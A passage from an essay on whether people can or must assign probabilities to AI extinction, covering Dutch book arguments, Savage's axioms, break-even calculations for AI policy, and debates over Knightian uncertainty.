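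The last rule is that if two events cannot happen together, a ticket that pays if either happens must cost the same as the two separate tickets combined. Suppose one ticket pays if the first catastrophe of the century is an engineered disease, and another pays if it is a nuclear war. The person names $0.04 for the disease, $0.03 for the war and $0.10 for a ticket that pays in either case. The opponent buys the two separate tickets for $0.07 and sells the person the combined one for $0.10. If either event happens, the opponent collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If neither happens, no ticket pays. The opponent keeps $0.03 in every case. If the combined ticket cost less than $0.07, the opponent would profit by taking the opposite sides, so its price must be exactly $0.07.

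These rules are the standard axioms of probability: no probability is negative, an event that is certain has a probability of 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Anyone whose prices break one of these axioms is open to a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955, that if prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. This is because when prices are probabilities, every bet has an expected value of zero by those probabilities, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so there cannot be one.

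Hickman's sceptic shows how easily someone can break the rules without noticing. Leaving aside who would collect, the sceptic's figures price a $1 million ticket on extinction at $1 and a $1 million ticket on a cyberattack followed by extinction at $10. An opponent can buy the first ticket from the sceptic and sell them the second. The opponent keeps the $9 difference whatever happens, because whenever the ticket they sold pays out, so does the one they bought.

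### Why a certain loss would matter

This result is about prices, and it takes further argument to show that a person with incoherent beliefs is irrational. The simplest argument, that they will lose money, fails because they may decline to bet or never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit them. A careless opponent could even give them a certain gain. If someone sold both tickets to the person who priced them at $0.10 and $0.80, that person would pay $0.90 and collect $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and points out that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of a certain gain would seem to recommend being incoherent.

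Ramsey had a better explanation. He wrote that if someone's beliefs broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he thought absurd. Holding both tickets is equivalent to holding a dollar, so someone who would sell the two tickets for $0.90, but would not sell a dollar for $0.90, has put two values on the same thing. On this reading, the Dutch book reveals an inconsistency in how the person values the tickets, whether or not anyone exploits it. But the explanation applies only to people who put a value on each ticket, so someone who has no price for them has not contradicted themselves in this way.

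Ramsey's explanation also assumes that people who would accept each of several bets would accept all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because they could lose both and have to walk home. Their refusal is consistent, because the second bet is worse for them once they have taken the first. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the bets should pay in units of utility instead of dollars, but this requires a way to measure utility, which de Finetti's argument does not supply.

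A subtler problem is that the link between credences and prices already assumes part of the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the point to Brian Hedden (2013). To work out that a ticket is worth $0.10 to someone with a credence of 10%, we weigh a possible gain by 0.10 and a possible loss by 0.90, which takes for granted that their credences in the event and its absence add up to 1. Suppose their credences really are 0.10 and 0.80. If they weigh the gain by 0.10 and the loss by 0.80, a price of q for the ticket on the catastrophe is fair when

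0.10 × (1 − q) − 0.80 × q = 0,

so q is about $0.11. The same calculation for the other ticket gives about $0.89. These prices add up to $1, and no opponent can exploit them, even though the credences behind them break the rules. The Dutch book is therefore a sound argument about prices, but it only reaches beliefs with the help of an assumption about how people turn beliefs into prices.

Strict coherence is also beyond any human. Mathematical truths are certain, so a coherent person must put a probability of 1 on every theorem, including those nobody has proved. Someone who is 80% sure of a theorem may be judging the evidence well and still be incoherent. Many philosophers therefore treat coherence as an ideal. This objection matters less for AI extinction, because anyone can check that their probabilities of extinction and survival add up to 100%.

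### Whether betting defines a credence or measures it

De Finetti said he was giving an "operational definition" of probability, a phrase he took from physics. In philosophy, an operational definition usually identifies a quantity with the procedure for measuring it. Berkovitz reports that several philosophers, including Donald Gillies, James Joyce, Lina Eriksson and Hájek, read de Finetti this way, so that a credence is nothing more than a person's disposition to bet at certain prices. This reading makes his theory easy to attack, because people have beliefs they would never bet on.

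Berkovitz argues that de Finetti meant betting to measure credences a person already has, as a voltmeter measures a battery's voltage. De Finetti wrote that an observer can't see a person's opinions directly but can test them through the person's decisions. He also worried that people might not value money in proportion to its amount, or might name a false price to outwit an opponent. If a credence were just the price a person named, that price could not be false.

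His later change of method points the same way. In order to get rid of the opponent, he replaced the bets with a penalty based on the Brier score. If a person's credence is p and they report q, their expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when they report q = p. As Berkovitz notes, nothing in de Finetti's writings suggests that he thought he had changed the definition of probability, as he would have done if the bets had defined it. Berkovitz concedes that some of de Finetti's sentences do support the other reading, but the measurement reading seems to fit the later work better.

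The new method penalises incoherent forecasts too. Someone who reports 0.10 for the catastrophe and 0.80 for its absence gets a total penalty of 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45 if it happens and 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.15 and 0.85 would have given penalties of 1.445 and 0.045. The coherent pair has the lower penalty in both cases, so the person could have known in advance that their first answer was worse.

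The dispute affects what we can infer about people who decline to give a probability of AI extinction. If betting measures a credence, it may reveal one that a person already had but kept private, as Neel Nanda may have done. But it may also create the number. Berkovitz observes that people would often have to bet on events they had never considered, and would work out a probability only when invited to bet. If an interviewer presses a reluctant expert and gets "about 10%", that doesn't show the expert held that credence before being asked.

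### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Ramsey and de Finetti's betting argument starts with money as the measure of value and derives probabilities. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead with known probabilities, as in a lottery, and showed how a consistent person's choices reveal the utility of each prize. Savage started with only a person's preferences and derived both probabilities and utilities from them.

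His theory has three ingredients. A *state* is a description of the world that is complete enough to determine the result of anything the person might do. A *consequence* is such a result. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. For the town council in the earlier example, the states are "flood" and "no flood". If the council builds a barrier, the town spends 2 units and stays intact in both states, while if it does nothing, the town loses 50 units in the flood state and nothing in the other.

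In Savage's theory, states may concern chance events or facts that are already settled. Pawitan and Lee point out that the theory applies to a bet on a finished horse race just as it does to a bet on next week's race, provided the bettor doesn't know who won. Whether humans could control a superintelligent AI may also be a settled fact, and the theory still allows a person to have a probability for it.

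### Completeness and the sure-thing principle

Savage's first axiom is that a person's preferences rank all acts, which requires completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference differs from being unable to compare the acts. Someone who is indifferent between two acts will choose either one if it comes with an extra dollar, whereas someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers a first act to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. People often defend transitivity by arguing that someone who violates it is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them back where they started but poorer.

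Completeness covers far more than the choices people face. Any assignment of consequences to states counts as an act, so the council must be able to rank imaginary acts, such as one that ruins the town if the river stays low and enriches it if the river floods. Savage recognised that a theory could leave some acts incomparable, but advised against building one. Pawitan and Lee think that gaps in people's preferences are unlikely to be a problem in statistics. They are much more likely to be a problem for AI extinction, because few people have compared even the realistic options.

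Under Savage's second axiom, the sure-thing principle, a choice between two options should not depend on cases in which both give the same result. Suppose a person prefers a bet that pays $100 if horse A wins a race to one that pays $100 if horse B wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 if horse C wins, the person should still prefer the bet that includes A, because both bets pay the same if C wins. More generally, if two acts have the same consequence whenever an event E does not happen, replacing that consequence with another in both acts should not change the preference between them.

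Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, so he buys it without knowing who will win. The example is persuasive, but Pawitan and Lee note that it illustrates a weaker principle called dominance. The businessman compares only two acts, and buying is better whichever party wins. The sure-thing principle involves four acts, and people violate it more readily.

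The French economist Maurice Allais demonstrated this in 1952. In the version below, a person must choose between gambles A and B, then between C and D. The payoff of each gamble depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
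| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Most people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then D, which offers five times as much as C for a slightly smaller chance of winning. But A and B have the same result on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so the sure-thing principle requires a person who chooses A to choose C. No utility function fits both popular choices. Let U be the utility of each prize, with a utility of zero for winning nothing. Then preferring A to B means that 0.11 × U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × U($2,500,000), and preferring D to C means that it is smaller.

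Savage himself first gave the popular answers, A and D. When he saw that they violated his principle, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". As Pawitan and Lee remark, he could equally well have kept D and switched from A to B, since the principle requires only that the two choices match. His response shows that he meant the axioms as rules for how people should choose, so evidence that people choose otherwise did not refute them. But someone who understands the conflict and still prefers A and D can reject the principle, and then Savage's theorem does not apply to them. Daniel Ellsberg later found that people's choices also violate the principle when they bet on an urn whose contents are partly unknown.

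### The other axioms

The third axiom is that a person ranks consequences the same way in every state. This often fails in practice. Money may matter less to someone who is seriously ill, for example, and an extreme case is a prize that would be worthless after extinction. The fourth is that the size of the prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on. Someone who would rather bet on horse B than on horse A for a $100 prize would also choose B for a $200 prize. The fifth is that the person prefers some consequences to others, since otherwise their choices would reveal nothing.

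These five axioms are enough to rank events by probability. If a person can bet on either A or B for the same prize and prefers to bet on B, they treat B as more probable. Nothing else can explain the preference, since the prize is the same and they care only about winning it. Completeness ensures that any two events can be ranked against each other. The sure-thing principle gives the ranking the structure of a probability, in that if B ranks above A, then "B or C" ranks above "A or C" for any non-null event C that excludes both.

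### From a ranking to a number

Ranking events by likelihood does not by itself give them numerical probabilities. Someone who thinks a catastrophe less likely than its absence might have a credence of 1% or 49%. Savage's sixth axiom makes it possible to derive a number from the ranking. It assumes that, for any strict preference between two acts, the person can divide the states into pieces so small that changing an act's outcome on any one piece would not reverse the preference. A long run of coin tosses can provide the pieces.

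Suppose a person can choose between getting $100 if the catastrophe happens and getting $100 if a coin lands heads several times in a row. They would rather bet on the catastrophe than on seven heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. But they would rather bet on six heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, than on the catastrophe. Their probability for the catastrophe must then lie between 0.8% and 1.6%.

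More tosses narrow the range. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, and a ticket can win the prize on any number of them. If the person would rather bet on the catastrophe than hold a ticket for 12 sequences, but would rather hold a ticket for 13 than bet on the catastrophe, their probability lies between 1.17% and 1.27%. With twenty tosses there are more than a million sequences, and the person's answers narrow the range to about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. As the number of tosses grows, only one probability remains compatible with all the answers. The person only has to be as willing to bet on any one sequence as on any other; they needn't assume that the coin has an objective 50% chance of landing heads.

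Every step of the procedure depends on completeness. Someone might be sure that the catastrophe is more likely than ten heads in a row (about 0.1%) and less likely than three (12.5%), but have no preference about bets between those limits. The procedure then gives only a range for their probability.

The sixth axiom also rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Suppose someone prefers receiving $100 to receiving nothing. By the axiom, they must still prefer the $100 even if taking it would lead to extinction in some sufficiently improbable event, perhaps a hundred heads in a row. Some people would say that no sum could justify any added risk of extinction. If they are sincere, they reject the axiom, so Savage's theorem does not show that they have a probability.

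### What the theorem proves

Once events have probabilities, the person can measure utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The worst consequence is given a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. A middling consequence has a utility of 0.3 if the person is indifferent between it and a 30% chance of the best with a 70% chance of the worst. A seventh axiom extends the method to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Roughly, if a person likes every possible consequence of one act at least as much as another act as a whole, the axiom requires them to like the first act at least as much as the second.

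Savage's representation theorem can then be stated exactly. A person's preferences satisfy the seven axioms if and only if there are a single probability P over the events, divisible as finely as the coin tosses require, and a utility function U, limited at both ends, such that the person ranks acts by expected utility. With finitely many consequences, and writing P(f = c) for the probability that act f leads to consequence c, the person likes act g at least as much as act f exactly when

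Σ P(g = c) × U(c) ≥ Σ P(f = c) × U(c),

where each sum runs over all the consequences. P is the only probability that fits, and U is fixed apart from the choice of its zero and its unit.

The theorem applies to a complete and very rich set of preferences. A legislature's single vote on an AI bill reveals only one comparison out of infinitely many, and a wide range of probabilities and utilities would fit it. The vote does not show that the legislature has the other preferences, or that they would satisfy the axioms. Anyone who infers a probability from a policy decision has to show both, because the theorem assumes them.

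The theorem also shows only that the person chooses *as if* they held a probability and maximised expected utility. They need not calculate anything or know that the probability exists, just as a cyclist can balance without solving an equation. The theorem therefore covers even people who sincerely deny having a number in mind, but this also makes it a weaker account of what they believe. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that Savage's kind of argument and the Dutch book both depend on connecting beliefs to preferences. Judging the evidence well is different from preferring one bet to another.

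The statistician Dennis Lindley demanded that anyone who rejects the theorem's conclusion say which axiom they reject, since the conclusion follows from the axioms. This is a fair demand of people who decline to put a probability on AI extinction, and most of them have not answered it explicitly. The obvious axiom for them to reject is completeness. Someone who has no view on whether extinction is more or less likely than five heads in a row lacks a preference that Savage assumes everyone has, and Savage does not prove that they ought to have it.

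### Coherence and accuracy

Someone who satisfies every axiom can still be badly wrong. One person might price a $1 ticket on a catastrophe at $0.00001 and one on its absence at $0.99999, while another prices them at $0.90 and $0.10. Each pair adds up to $1, so no opponent can make a Dutch book against either person. Both are coherent, although one puts the probability at 0.001% and the other at 90%. Hájek has complained that a theory with so few requirements permits states of mind we would normally call crazy.

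Berkovitz replies that de Finetti considered coherence only a small part of what makes a probability good. De Finetti wanted probabilities to be useful guides under uncertainty, so he expected people to reach them by reasoning rigorously from all the information available. If that is right, de Finetti would have had some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor when they ask forecasters to explain where their figures come from. A forecaster can't answer them by pointing out that everyone acts on some probability, because that doesn't make the forecaster's own probability a good one.

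Coherent people who start with very different probabilities tend to converge when evidence is plentiful. Suppose two people are estimating how often a bent coin lands heads. One starts at 50%, as if they had seen one head and one tail, and the other at 91%, as if they had seen ten heads and one tail. They then see 300 heads in 1,000 tosses. If both update by the rules of probability, the first arrives at 301/1,002, or 30.0%, and the second at 310/1,011, or 30.7%. De Finetti thought that such agreement was all people could mean by calling a probability objective. There is no comparable series of trials for AI extinction, so two people who start at 0.001% and 90% can remain coherent, take account of everything they learn, and still be far apart when a government has to decide.

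## Working back from a policy choice to odds on AI extinction

A government has to adopt some policy, and critics of declining to give a probability argue that anyone can infer one from that policy. An expected-utility calculation normally starts with a credence and finds the best option. The reverse calculation starts with the option someone chose and finds their implied odds, which are the probabilities at which that option would be best given their values. If Savage's theorem applies to the person, their implied odds roughly measure a probability they already act on.

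The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends the general idea in an argument about charity. People who object to spending money on shrimp welfare often say that nobody can precisely quantify a shrimp's suffering or compare it with human needs. Chappell replies that donors have limited money, so they must trade causes off against each other. A donor who leaves shrimp out of the comparison because their suffering is hard to measure has in effect given it a weight of zero, which may be further from the truth than a rough guess. By the same reasoning, a government that leaves extinction out of a cost-benefit analysis because nobody can estimate its probability has treated that probability as zero.

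This is fair to a government that ignores the danger. But a government that considers the danger and then turns down an expensive policy may only think that extinction is too unlikely to justify the expense. How unlikely it would have to be depends on the policy. Chappell argues only against people who say that some things cannot be quantified even in principle, and he accepts that there can be practical reasons to worry about too much quantification. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons are mostly practical.

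### The break-even probability

Suppose a policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk of extinction. Let p be the probability of extinction without the policy, and L the loss if extinction happens. Without the policy, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L. The policy is worth adopting if

C + (1 − r) × p × L < p × L,

which simplifies to p > C / (r × L). The break-even probability, at which the expected benefit of the policy equals its cost, is therefore

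p* = C / (r × L).

In the flood example, the barrier cost 2, removed all of the risk and prevented a loss of 50, so p* was 2 / (1 × 50) = 4%.

Now suppose the US government is considering an AI policy that would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. When US agencies write safety rules, they commonly value a life at about $10 million, a figure based on how much money people accept or give up for small changes in their own risk of death. At that value, the deaths of 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, and

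p* = $100 billion / (0.1 × $3.3 quadrillion) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

An official who accepts these figures and rejects the policy because it costs too much is acting as if the probability of extinction were below 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. The median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a probability more than ten times as high, and the median AI expert gave one a hundred times as high. The official is making the same decision as someone confident that the probability is very low, even if the official says the risk is too uncertain to put a number on.

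The result is very sensitive to r. If the policy removes only 1% of the risk, p* rises to 0.3%, and an official could reject the policy while believing that the probability of extinction is close to the superforecasters' median.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 30% |

If r is below about 0.003%, p* is over 100%, so the policy would not be worth its cost even if extinction were certain without it. Two officials who assign the same probability to extinction can therefore vote differently if they disagree about whether the policy would work. Costs and probabilities must also cover the same period. If the policy costs $100 billion a year for ten years, C is $1 trillion, and with r at 10% the break-even probability for the decade is 0.3%.

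A single choice sets either an upper or a lower limit on the implied odds, not both. Someone who rejects the $100 billion policy but would pay $1 billion for the same reduction in risk implies odds between 0.0003% and 0.03%. Further choices could narrow the range, as extra coin tosses do in Savage's procedure, but governments seldom face such a neat series of options.

### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

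The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied similar reasoning to real budgets in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), calling the method "inverse cost-benefit analysis". According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner divided a government's annual spending on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the annual probability implied by the spending. This is the break-even formula with r set to 1, which assumes the spending removes the whole risk.

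One of Posner's examples is an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, the loss would be $3 quadrillion. Governments were spending about $4 million a year on the danger, which implies an annual probability of impact of about 1 in 800 million. The estimated annual probability is about 1 in 250,000, roughly three thousand times higher, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

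Posner compared the implied probability of 1 in 800 million with a scientific estimate and blamed the difference on the budget, so he did not need to claim that any official believed the figure. With AI extinction, a critic who thinks the implied odds are too low must compare them with somebody's credence, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any available credence is good enough for that. Posner did not apply the method to AI. According to Parson, he set aside the danger of superintelligent machines because it was decades of scientific progress away.

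The result also depends on how people value the loss. For a ten-kilometre asteroid that would kill everyone, Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that to allow for future people, and valued each life at only $50,000. The implied probability was then about 1 in 100 million, close to the scientific estimate, and current spending looked about right. At $2 million per life, the implied probability would be forty times lower and the spending would look far too small. Posner used the lower value because he thought people care much less, per unit of risk, about probabilities below one in a million. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for this persuasive.

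Parson's more technical objection is that Posner compared total spending with the total risk, whereas the right budget depends on what an extra dollar would achieve. Let E be the spending and P the probability that remains, and suppose that raising E by 1% lowers P by a%. The total of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, is lowest when

E / L = a × P.

Posner's ratio therefore equals the probability only if a = 1. If a were 0.1, a government that spent the right amount would have a ratio of a tenth of the true probability. The implied probability of the two-kilometre impact would then be about 1 in 80 million instead of 1 in 800 million. That is still hundreds of times lower than the scientific estimate, so Posner's conclusion about asteroids still holds. But if no amount of money could reduce a risk, the right budget would be zero however likely the disaster was, and the probability could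 not be inferred from the budget.

It can also be unclear which spending to count. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports a talk in which Posner considered a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. He put the loss at $1 quadrillion and federal spending at $2 billion a year, which implies an annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason objected that intelligence work, military operations against terrorists and medical research also reduce the danger, and guessed that counting them would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Anyone who tried this calculation with AI would have to decide whether to count the money companies spend on making their products controllable.

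Posner later seemed more doubtful about putting probabilities on some dangers. In an online discussion at the Washington Post, a reader claimed to be at greater risk from cars than from terrorists, and Posner asked how the reader could know that. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) took him to mean that probabilistic analysis cannot handle radical uncertainty, and accused him of abandoning the methods that had made him famous. His doubt is easier to reconcile with his earlier position than this criticism suggests. A government can use inverse cost-benefit analysis to work out which probability would justify its budget even if nobody knows the true one, though it can't use the method to determine whether the budget is too small.

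### Jones's calculation from probability to spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works in the opposite direction, assuming a probability of extinction and calculating how much a country should spend to lower it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person each year. If the danger will come within 10 to 20 years, this value would justify spending 5% to 10% of income annually, before allowing for how well the spending works. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

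This calculation places no value on future generations, so it doesn't rely on an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. They say some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent all future lives, and conclude that preventing it should always be everyone's top priority. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments don't need this argument, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

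Jones then builds a model in which the risk over the next decade is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, optimal spending is 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk from 0% to 2%, along with the other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, writes that Jones's practical conclusion is to spend at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

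The main result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. This comparison is not in his paper. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The recommended policy therefore costs about four times as much as it is worth, apparently because the model compares the whole benefit with one year of spending, although the spending continues for ten.

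In the model as published, spending nothing is best only if the risk is below about 0.24%. On Jones's assumptions, the first $100 billion would remove about 0.12% of the total risk, and the break-even formula then puts that threshold, p*, at about 2.4%, ten times higher. If that is right, a government could accept Jones's baseline risk of 1% and his assumptions about effectiveness and still be right to spend nothing. A decision not to spend is therefore weak evidence that a government thinks extinction very unlikely, unless everyone agrees on how much the money would achieve. Spending may still be justified, since some safety measures may be much more effective than the model assumes.

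### The odds implied by the 2024 essay

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability, but a critic might try to infer one from two figures in their essay in AI as Normal Technology. They write that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would "obviously be high enough" to make extinction a top priority for society. They also write that Lina Khan's estimate of 15% is about a thousand times the highest they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts that limit at about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700.

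The first remark implies little about their own probability. They advise governments to reject policies that would seem compelling only if the risk were urgent, so if they are consistent, they do not hold a credence of 10% or more. But they say only that 10% would be enough to make the risk urgent, not that a lower figure would be too low. They later say that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe that killed billions of people would have drastic implications, including an increase in spending by orders of magnitude. A critic could reply that rejecting such measures implies a probability below 1%. That would follow if they accepted the expected-utility calculation as a guide to policy, but they cite its drastic results as a reason to demand better evidence before using it.

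In the essay, 0.015% is the probability of extinction below which someone counts as a techno-optimist. The writers do not call themselves techno-optimists or say that their own credence is below that limit. They think the superforecasters' estimates "may be vast overestimates", but add that nobody can know for sure. They do not claim that such numbers are meaningless, and could not do so consistently, because their remark about techno-optimists shows that they find some probabilities of extinction reassuring and others alarming.

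Nor would someone at the limit have reason to ignore the danger. With a credence of 0.015% and a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, removing a tenth of the risk is worth

0.00015 × 0.1 × $3.3 quadrillion ≈ $50 billion.

A techno-optimist in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense should therefore reject the $100 billion policy but accept the same policy at $40 billion.

Their actual policy advice implies even less about their credence. They oppose restrictions on AI development partly because they expect restrictions to increase the risk of extinction. This makes r negative in the formula, so no probability of extinction could justify the restrictions. The policies they favor are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, so a person with any credence could support them.

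The critics' argument is stronger for a costly policy that Narayanan and Kapoor agree would reduce the risk. If they accepted that the $100 billion policy would remove a tenth of the risk but still rejected it, they could explain their choice by saying that the probability of extinction is below 0.03%. Their essay suggests a different reason, that a government can't legitimately impose such a cost on the basis of a figure it can't justify to the public. Rejecting the policy for that reason need not imply any odds.

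Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to acting on probabilities in general. Their essay mentions a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They write that if they agreed with the forecast, they would favor making a safe transition to human-level AI a global priority. They do agree that machines will probably meet the question's definition, which is based on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they think the definition is too weak to matter for policy. So they would let a probability set priorities if it came from forecasters with a good record and measured something that matters for policy.

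### Shapira and Alexander on giving a number

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, responded to the essay in August 2024 by going through an interview Kapoor gave about it. The episode description for Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor and Narayanan of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". Bayesian epistemology is the view that beliefs come in degrees, which should follow the rules of probability and change with the evidence as those rules require.

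The accusation seems misplaced. Someone can fully accept Bayesian epistemology and still think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the published probabilities of AI extinction have too little support.

Shapira has a better argument for asking people for their numbers. He has written that if everyone's probability were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests do not accept that range or object to the question, and he finds that people's views on policy often follow from their probability. The break-even formula supports his argument. A policy with a p* of 0.3% is worth adopting if the probability of extinction is 10% or 90%, but not if it is 0.1%. People who disagree about such a policy need to know only whether their probability is above or below 0.3%.

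Alexander had defended probabilities for unique events some months before the essay appeared, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He first makes the same point as Hickman, that numbers are clearer than words. For example, experts might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and say the same of the Andromeda galaxy, although only reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics.

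He also denies that a probability shows how much the speaker knows. A person should give 50% for heads on a fair coin, and also on a coin they suspect is biased if they have no idea which way. The number describes how likely the outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. This answers people who think that stating a number is a claim to expertise. It is less helpful to a government, which must often decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence, and so needs to know both an adviser's number and how firmly they hold it.

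Alexander's third argument is that forecasters' probabilities are useful. If Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, that number has practical advantages over any other. Events the group gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on the number would do better than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the event's probability. If someone objects on metaphysical grounds, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" instead, and says that his own shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

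The 20% has no track record or agreement among forecasters behind it. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

He adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find that absurd, which he takes as a sign that they know something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. They should then adjust the 50% to reflect what they know. But starting from 50% can lead to contradictions. Someone who knew nothing could equally well give 50% to destruction before 2050, 50% to destruction between 2050 and 2100, and 50% to destruction at any time before 2100. The first two add up to 100%, which contradicts the third.

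The rest of the argument does not depend on the 50% figure. Alexander asks where people end up after weighing everything they know and don't know, and writes that "if you land at some specific point", you can name it without claiming special expertise. Some people who decline to give a probability would accept that but say they don't land at a specific point. They can perhaps rule out 90% and one in a billion, but they have no reason to favor 0.01% over 1%, and the $100 billion policy is worth adopting at only one of those figures.

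## Knightian uncertainty and theories of choice without a single probability

Someone might rule out both 90% and one in a billion as the probability of AI extinction, but have no reason to favor 0.01% over 1%. Economists have discussed this kind of position for a century. In 1921 Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes each published a book arguing that people must often act on judgments they cannot turn into numbers. De Finetti and Savage then seemed to show that a consistent person always has a number, at least implicitly. Since the 1960s, other economists and statisticians have developed rules of choice that are as exact as Savage's but don't require people to settle on one probability.

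### Knight, Keynes and the underwriters at Lloyd's

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) counted an uncertainty as a risk if people could measure it. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia explain in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties* that he recognised two ways to do so. People can calculate a probability from general principles, as with a fair die, or count how often something happens among cases similar enough to group together, as a life insurer does. Where neither method works, they can only form what Knight called an estimate. He thought most business decisions rest on estimates, and that economists could not explain profit without them.

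*Decisions under Risk, Uncertainty and Ambiguity* defines uncertainty more broadly, to include cases in which people cannot foresee every possible state of the world. Savage's theory needs a list of states and the result of each act in each state. Someone worried about AI can add "something nobody has thought of" to the list, but can't say what a given law would achieve in that state.

Keynes treated a probability as the degree of belief in a conclusion that the evidence justifies, so two people with the same evidence ought to agree. De Finetti rejected that view. Keynes also denied that every such degree is a number. He thought that some probabilities can only be placed between numerical limits, and that some pairs can't be compared at all, because neither is greater and they are not equal. This amounts to rejecting completeness, three decades before Savage made it an axiom.

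Lloyd's of London was an obvious counterexample. Its underwriters would insure almost anything, including a business that depended on a coronation taking place on schedule, and setting a premium seems to require a probability. Knight called such prices almost "pure guesswork". Keynes answered that a premium shows only that the underwriter puts the probability below some figure. An underwriter who charges $20,000 for $1 million of cover presumably thinks the chance of paying out is under 2%, but may have no exact figure in mind. Keynes also noted that different brokers quoted different premiums on the same evidence.

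Keynes returned to the subject in 1937, writing that there was no scientific basis for "any calculable probability whatever" on matters such as the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention. In *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, Zappia (2022) points out that "calculable" may leave room for probabilities that aren't numbers. If so, Keynes was not saying that people know nothing about the chance of war.

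### Whether Knight denied subjective probabilities

People who decline to put a probability on AI extinction often cite Knight, but he may not have held the view they attribute to him. LeRoy and Singell argue in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987) that he accepted that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. They say he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse. This can happen because insured people take less care, or because the people most likely to make a claim are the most eager to buy insurance.

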